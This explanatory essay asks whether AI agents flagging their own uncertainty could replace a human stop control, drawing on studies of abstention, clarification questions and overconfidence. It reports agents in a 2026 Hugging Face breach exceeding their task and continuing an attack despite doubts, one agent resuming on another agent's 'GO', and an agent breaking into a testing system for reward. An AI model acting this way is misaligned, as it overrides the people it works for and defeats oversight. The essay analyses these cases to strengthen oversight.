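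OpenAI has turned to similar training since the Hugging Face breach. During the breach, 93% of the tasks that its agents discussed on their message board were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some agents tried riskier strategies the longer they reasoned, instead of giving up. OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent did a task as well as whether it finished. These graders reward an agent for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

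The grader has to check the method as well as the result. Suppose finishing a task earns 1 point and stopping earns 0.2. An agent with a 5% chance of finishing honestly should stop. But if it also sees a 50% chance of getting the answer by breaking into another company's servers, and the grader checks only the answer, the break-in has the higher expected reward. Stopping becomes the better choice only if the grader penalises the break-in or at least doesn't reward it.

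Rewarding every stop would create the opposite problem, because the agent would abandon any task that isn't broken but that it has less than a 20% chance of solving, including hard ones it could have solved. Lin and colleagues warn more generally that such training may teach a system to manipulate its signals of uncertainty without making fewer mistakes. Engineers can guard against this by deliberately breaking some tasks and rewarding the agent for saying a task is broken only when it is. That is harder for tasks like the 198 in ExploitGym that no model has ever solved, because the engineers may not know whether the agent was right to stop.

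## How well AI systems flag their own uncertainty

Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code is the best evidence on how often a deployed agent stops to ask questions. Across 500,000 sessions, users interrupted Claude more often as tasks got harder, but Claude's questions increased faster, more than doubling between the simplest tasks and the most complex.

People interrupt Claude more as they gain experience. Users with about ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent, and experienced users did so in about 9%. The share of sessions in which people let Claude act without approving each step also rose, from roughly 20% among newer users to over 40% by their 750th session. Anthropic suggests that people move from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction,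 and some newcomers may not have changed the default setting, which asks for approval.

Claude sorted samples of 500,000 turns and 500,000 interruptions by cause, and these were the most common:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
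| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | The requirements had changed | 5% |

Anthropic warns that Claude may not stop at the right moments, that it may ask unnecessary questions, and that Plan Mode, in which the agent presents a plan before it starts, may affect the numbers. The study also doesn't count the mistakes that neither Claude nor the user caught, so we can't calculate what share of mistakes Claude caught. The clinic's agent would look careful in these figures if it asked a hundred questions about file formats and none about twins.

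### Tests with a gap in the task

Researchers can measure a hit rate by giving a model questions it can't properly answer and recording how often it abstains, meaning it declines to give a definite answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) did this with 20 models and 20 sets of questions. The sets included questions with a false premise, an unclear intent or an answer that nobody knows, according to *TIAR* (2026), a later paper on training models to abstain. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Training models to reason step by step made them 24% worse at abstaining on average. A language model did the grading and matched human annotators 82.3% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

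Tests of newer models have found similar weaknesses. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared reasoning models with versions of the same models trained only to follow instructions. The reasoning versions tended to do worse when they should have abstained, and wrote at length and then answered anyway. Rewarding efficient reasoning improved abstention. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an open model on questions about images and documents. No configuration got halfway to the level expected of human experts, which the researchers estimated from other results rather than measured.

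Stopping to ask is an agent's equivalent of abstaining. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) put three to five gaps in the information given for each of 300 programming and database tasks. One task asked the agent to count "quick pit stops" in motor races without defining "quick". The agent could question a simulated expert, which gave the missing information only if a question targeted one of the gaps.

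With all the information supplied, the four models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to ask for the missing parts, they solved 5% to 39%. On coding tasks, the range fell from 67–85% to 1–9%. Solving a task required filling every gap in it, so an agent that asked about most of them could still fail. The table gives the share of gaps that each model asked about, which is its hit rate, and the share of its questions that targeted a gap:

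| Model | Database tasks: gaps found | Database tasks: useful questions | Coding tasks: gaps found | Coding tasks: useful questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14% | 55% | 24% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 54% | 27% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 36% | 36% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 54% | 35% | 26% |

On database tasks, Claude found gaps in instructions at more than four times the rate at which testers in Anthropic's approval-prompt study spotted dangerous commands (13.6%), although these are different tasks. Claude's rate was much lower on coding tasks, so a hit rate measured on one kind of work may not carry over to another.

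The program that runs a model also affects how often it asks for clarification. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four such programs on 48 tasks, removing or blurring the goal, the background information or the rules. Across these incomplete versions, agents asked for clarification in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs with three of the programs and 26.6% with the fourth. Since the models were the same in all four, a company may be able to make its model ask more often without retraining it. The newest OpenAI model tested was GPT-5.6 Sol, so the figures may understate how often GPT-6 Astra would ask.

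### Confident mistakes

Agents seem to ask mainly when they can't continue. In *AM-Bench*, agents often got stuck when the goal was missing, and they completed only 14% of those tasks. When the researchers removed a rule instead, agents completed 77.5% of the tasks, about the same as with full instructions, but every completed run broke the rules the researchers had in mind.

Huang and colleagues estimated how often agents would have succeeded if every agent that asked a question had received full information. The success rate would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when a rule was missing. The second gain is small because few agents asked. With full information, agents succeeded in about three-quarters of runs, so a gain of 3.2 points implies that agents asked a question in roughly one run in 20.

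Nobody told the clinic's agent to keep twins' records apart, so it may seem unfair to fail the agent for breaking that rule.

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) found the same pattern in models that interpret instructions for robots. The researchers tested six models on 6,069 pairs of images and instructions. When the object in the instruction was missing from the scene, the models declined 41.3% of the time. When the instruction could refer to more than one object, they declined only 2.6% of the time. If a robot is told to pick up a bowl and there are two on the counter, it can pick one up and carry on, even if it is the wrong one. Giving GPT-5.4 more time to reason made it less likely to decline.

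An agent's estimate of its chances of success can be badly wrong. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents predicted a 77% chance of success but succeeded only 22% of the time. If such an agent were told to ask before proceeding whenever it judged failure more likely than success, it would go ahead on a typical task without asking, even though it would fail nearly four times in five.

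Agents tended to distinguish likely successes from likely failures better before starting a task than when reviewing finished work, although the difference was not always significant. This is possibly because a review follows the same reasoning that produced the mistake. Telling the agent to look for bugs gave the best-calibrated estimates, so designers may get better-calibrated answers by asking what is wrong with the work than by asking whether it succeeded.

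A model's internal activity may reveal doubt that the agent doesn't express. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) tested this on multi-step command-line, database and Python tasks. In three small open models, internal activity predicted success better than measures based on the agent's text. This is early evidence that such methods can work for actions as well as for factual questions. They would help in the clinic only if the agent's internal activity differed when the two records belonged to twins.

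### Doubts that did not lead to a stop

In other cases, the agent expresses doubt and carries on. Trinh and colleagues used a language model to sort more than 3,600 failed runs by cause. In 45% of the Claude Opus 4.6 runs classed as alignment failures, Claude had written in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted its work anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reported a similar pattern in reasoning models, which registered internally that a problem had no solution but often failed to say so.

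Two of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 expressed doubts about the attack but went on with it. One wrote that it was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky, but continued because it might achieve the goal. Another wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and paused. A third agent then posted "GO" on the shared message board with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent took this as authorisation and resumed.

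Some agents refused to join the attack. One called what the others were doing "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." Those who refused were probably a small minority. METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in, although agents recognised that it was outside their task. Some of the remaining agents may have been busy with something else rather than refusing on principle.

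The agent that paused had recognised the problem and stopped in time. Its pause failed because it accepted permission from another agent that had no authority to grant it. When an agent stops itself, the software therefore has to keep it stopped until an authorised person answers, because an agent that controls its own pause can also end it.

Training may have taught the agents to set their doubts aside. OpenAI describes an earlier case in which an agent had to recreate a software package. In its reasoning, the agent asked whether it was allowed to break into the testing system and copy the original, and concluded, "We just need solve. Fine." It then did both and received a high reward. Rewarding a run like that reinforces the decision to go ahead along with the rest of the agent's behaviour.

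OpenAI measured how readily a model would compromise its surroundings during ExploitGym tasks. Adding OpenAI's ChatGPT instructions and controls could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. The July agents ran without them. Like OpenAI's monitoring result, this finding comes from a test done after the breach.

### Too many questions

Trinh and colleagues scored models on both the gaps they found and the share of their questions that were useful, because an agent that asked about everything would find every gap, but nobody would want to use it. An agent that found four of five gaps by asking 50 questions would score only 14.5%, because 46 of those questions would have found no gap.

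By this measure, a model that asks more questions does not always ask better ones. Nearly three-quarters of Claude's questions on coding tasks did not address any of the listed gaps, and Claude still overlooked about two-thirds of those gaps. Some of the questions may have been sensible, since the simulated expert treated anything outside its list as irrelevant, but a person would have had to answer all of them.

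Most of the gaps in the database tasks became apparent only once the work was under way, so Claude could not ask about everything at the start, which would have been more convenient for users. When Trinh and colleagues gave it the task descriptions but no access to the databases, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites a proof by Plaut and colleagues that agents must keep asking questions in proportion to how long they run, or risk catastrophe.

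A question is also wasted if the user can't answer it. *Asking What Matters* (2026) argues that a good question must be about something that affects the result and that a typical user would know. The clinic's receptionist can find out whether two patients are twins, but she can only guess if the agent asks her which database index to rebuild.

Training can improve both the number of questions and their quality. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model with 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and deducted 0.1 for each that didn't. Under those terms, a question is worth asking when it has more than a 25% chance of being useful:

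0.3q − 0.1(1 − q) > 0 when q > 0.25

The model also earned a final reward for the share of gaps it had found, which further encouraged it to ask. On 30 new tasks of each type, it found more gaps and wasted fewer questions. Training on database tasks alone also helped with coding tasks, and vice versa. This suggests that the model had learned something general about when to ask, but 30 tasks is a small test. A designer would also have to set the deduction according to how much an interruption burdens the user.

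### What people do when an agent flags a problem

These studies measure what the agent does, but none shows whether a busy person would read its flag properly and make the right decision. The expert in *HiL-Bench* was a program that gave the right answer whenever a question was on target, and in *AM-Bench* nobody answered. The Claude Code study counted Claude's questions but didn't assess the replies.

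The closest evidence suggests that users may not give an agent's questions proper attention. The testers approved about 86% of dangerous commands even though prompts asked them for a decision. In the alarm experiment by Bliss and colleagues, the share of alarms that people responded to roughly matched the share that were real. If users treated Claude's questions on the coding tasks the same way, they would give proper attention to only about a quarter of them. Claude Code's users also turn off approval prompts more often as they gain experience, and might come to ignore frequent flags too.

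A flag may still work better than a routine prompt. It can point to a specific doubt, and if flags are rare, each one gives the user a reason to look. The form of the question probably matters too. A user can approve "Delete this record?" out of habit, but to answer "Are Daniel and David Reed the same person?" she has to think about the two names. Users reject Claude Code's plans much more often than its permission prompts, which weakly supports this idea.

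To test whether an agent's flags help staff stop failures, an employer could plant failures in ordinary work and have the agent flag some of them. If staff stopped flagged failures no more often than unflagged ones, the flags would not be helping.

### How many failures escape both

People and agents can each catch failures that the other misses, so their rates need to be combined. Suppose people in a workplace notice 14% of failures unaided, roughly the testers' rate, and the agent flags 60%. The 60% is invented, though it is close to Claude's score on the database tasks. No study has measured such a rate for an agent in ordinary use.

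If people always respond correctly to a flag, and their misses are independent of the agent's, the share of failures that escape both is

0.86 × 0.40 = 0.344, or about 34%

If the misses overlap fully, people notice only failures that the agent has already flagged, so all of the 40% that the agent misses escape. The true figure may be closer to 40% than to 34%. In the approval-prompt study, testers caught only about 5% of the dangerous commands that the automatic classifier had let through. At that rate, 38% of failures would escape here, though an agent's own flags may overlap with people's judgement differently.

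These results also depend on people responding correctly to every flag. Let r be the share of flagged failures that people stop, and u the share of unflagged failures that they notice. The share that escapes is then

0.60 × (1 − r) + 0.40 × (1 − u)

where u is 14% if the misses are independent and zero if they overlap fully.

| Flagged failures that people stop | Escape if misses are independent | Escape if misses overlap fully |
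|---|---|---|
| All | 34% | 40% |
| Three in four | 49% | 55% |
| Half | 64% | 70% |

If staff mishandle one flagged failure in four, another 15% of all failures get through. People watching unaided prevent at most about 6% of failures in this table. With these numbers, an employer would gain more by improving how staff respond to flags than by telling them to watch the screen more closely. Better displays or training could change that. If people noticed half of all failures unaided and responded correctly to every flag, only 20% would escape, assuming people's misses were independent of the system's.

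### Whether self-flagging could replace the button

The calculation gives some support to relying on the agent alone. In this example, the agent recognises over four times as many failures as people do. It doesn't tire as a person does, and it can flag a doubt before acting, which matters most when the action is irreversible. If people watching unaided prevent so few failures, an employer might reasonably stop paying someone to watch.

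A stop control is worth keeping even if no one watches the system. Keeping it takes little effort, and someone who isn't watching can still learn of a failure from a customer, a colleague or an automatic alert. A person who responds to an agent's flag may also need the control to halt the agent's scheduled jobs or the other agents it has started.

The button also covers the cases where self-flagging is weakest. An agent that is confidently wrong raises no flag, nor does one that recognises a problem and decides to continue. In the July breach, many agents knew they were exceeding their task, and people had to cut off their access. A company that relied only on flags would have depended on the judgement of the agents that had gone wrong.

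Anthropic treats self-flagging as a supplement to human oversight. It also argues against requiring people to approve every action, because this would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Self-flagging could more plausibly replace some of those routine approvals than replace the stop control. An employer would first need to measure how many failures the agent flags in that job, because Claude flagged a much smaller share of failures in coding tasks than in database tasks.

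In the clinic, the first sign of trouble might be a phone call from a mother asking why one of her twins has no record. The agent was not uncertain about deleting the record, so it raised no flag. The receptionist now knows something is wrong and needs a way to stop the agent before it deletes another patient's record.
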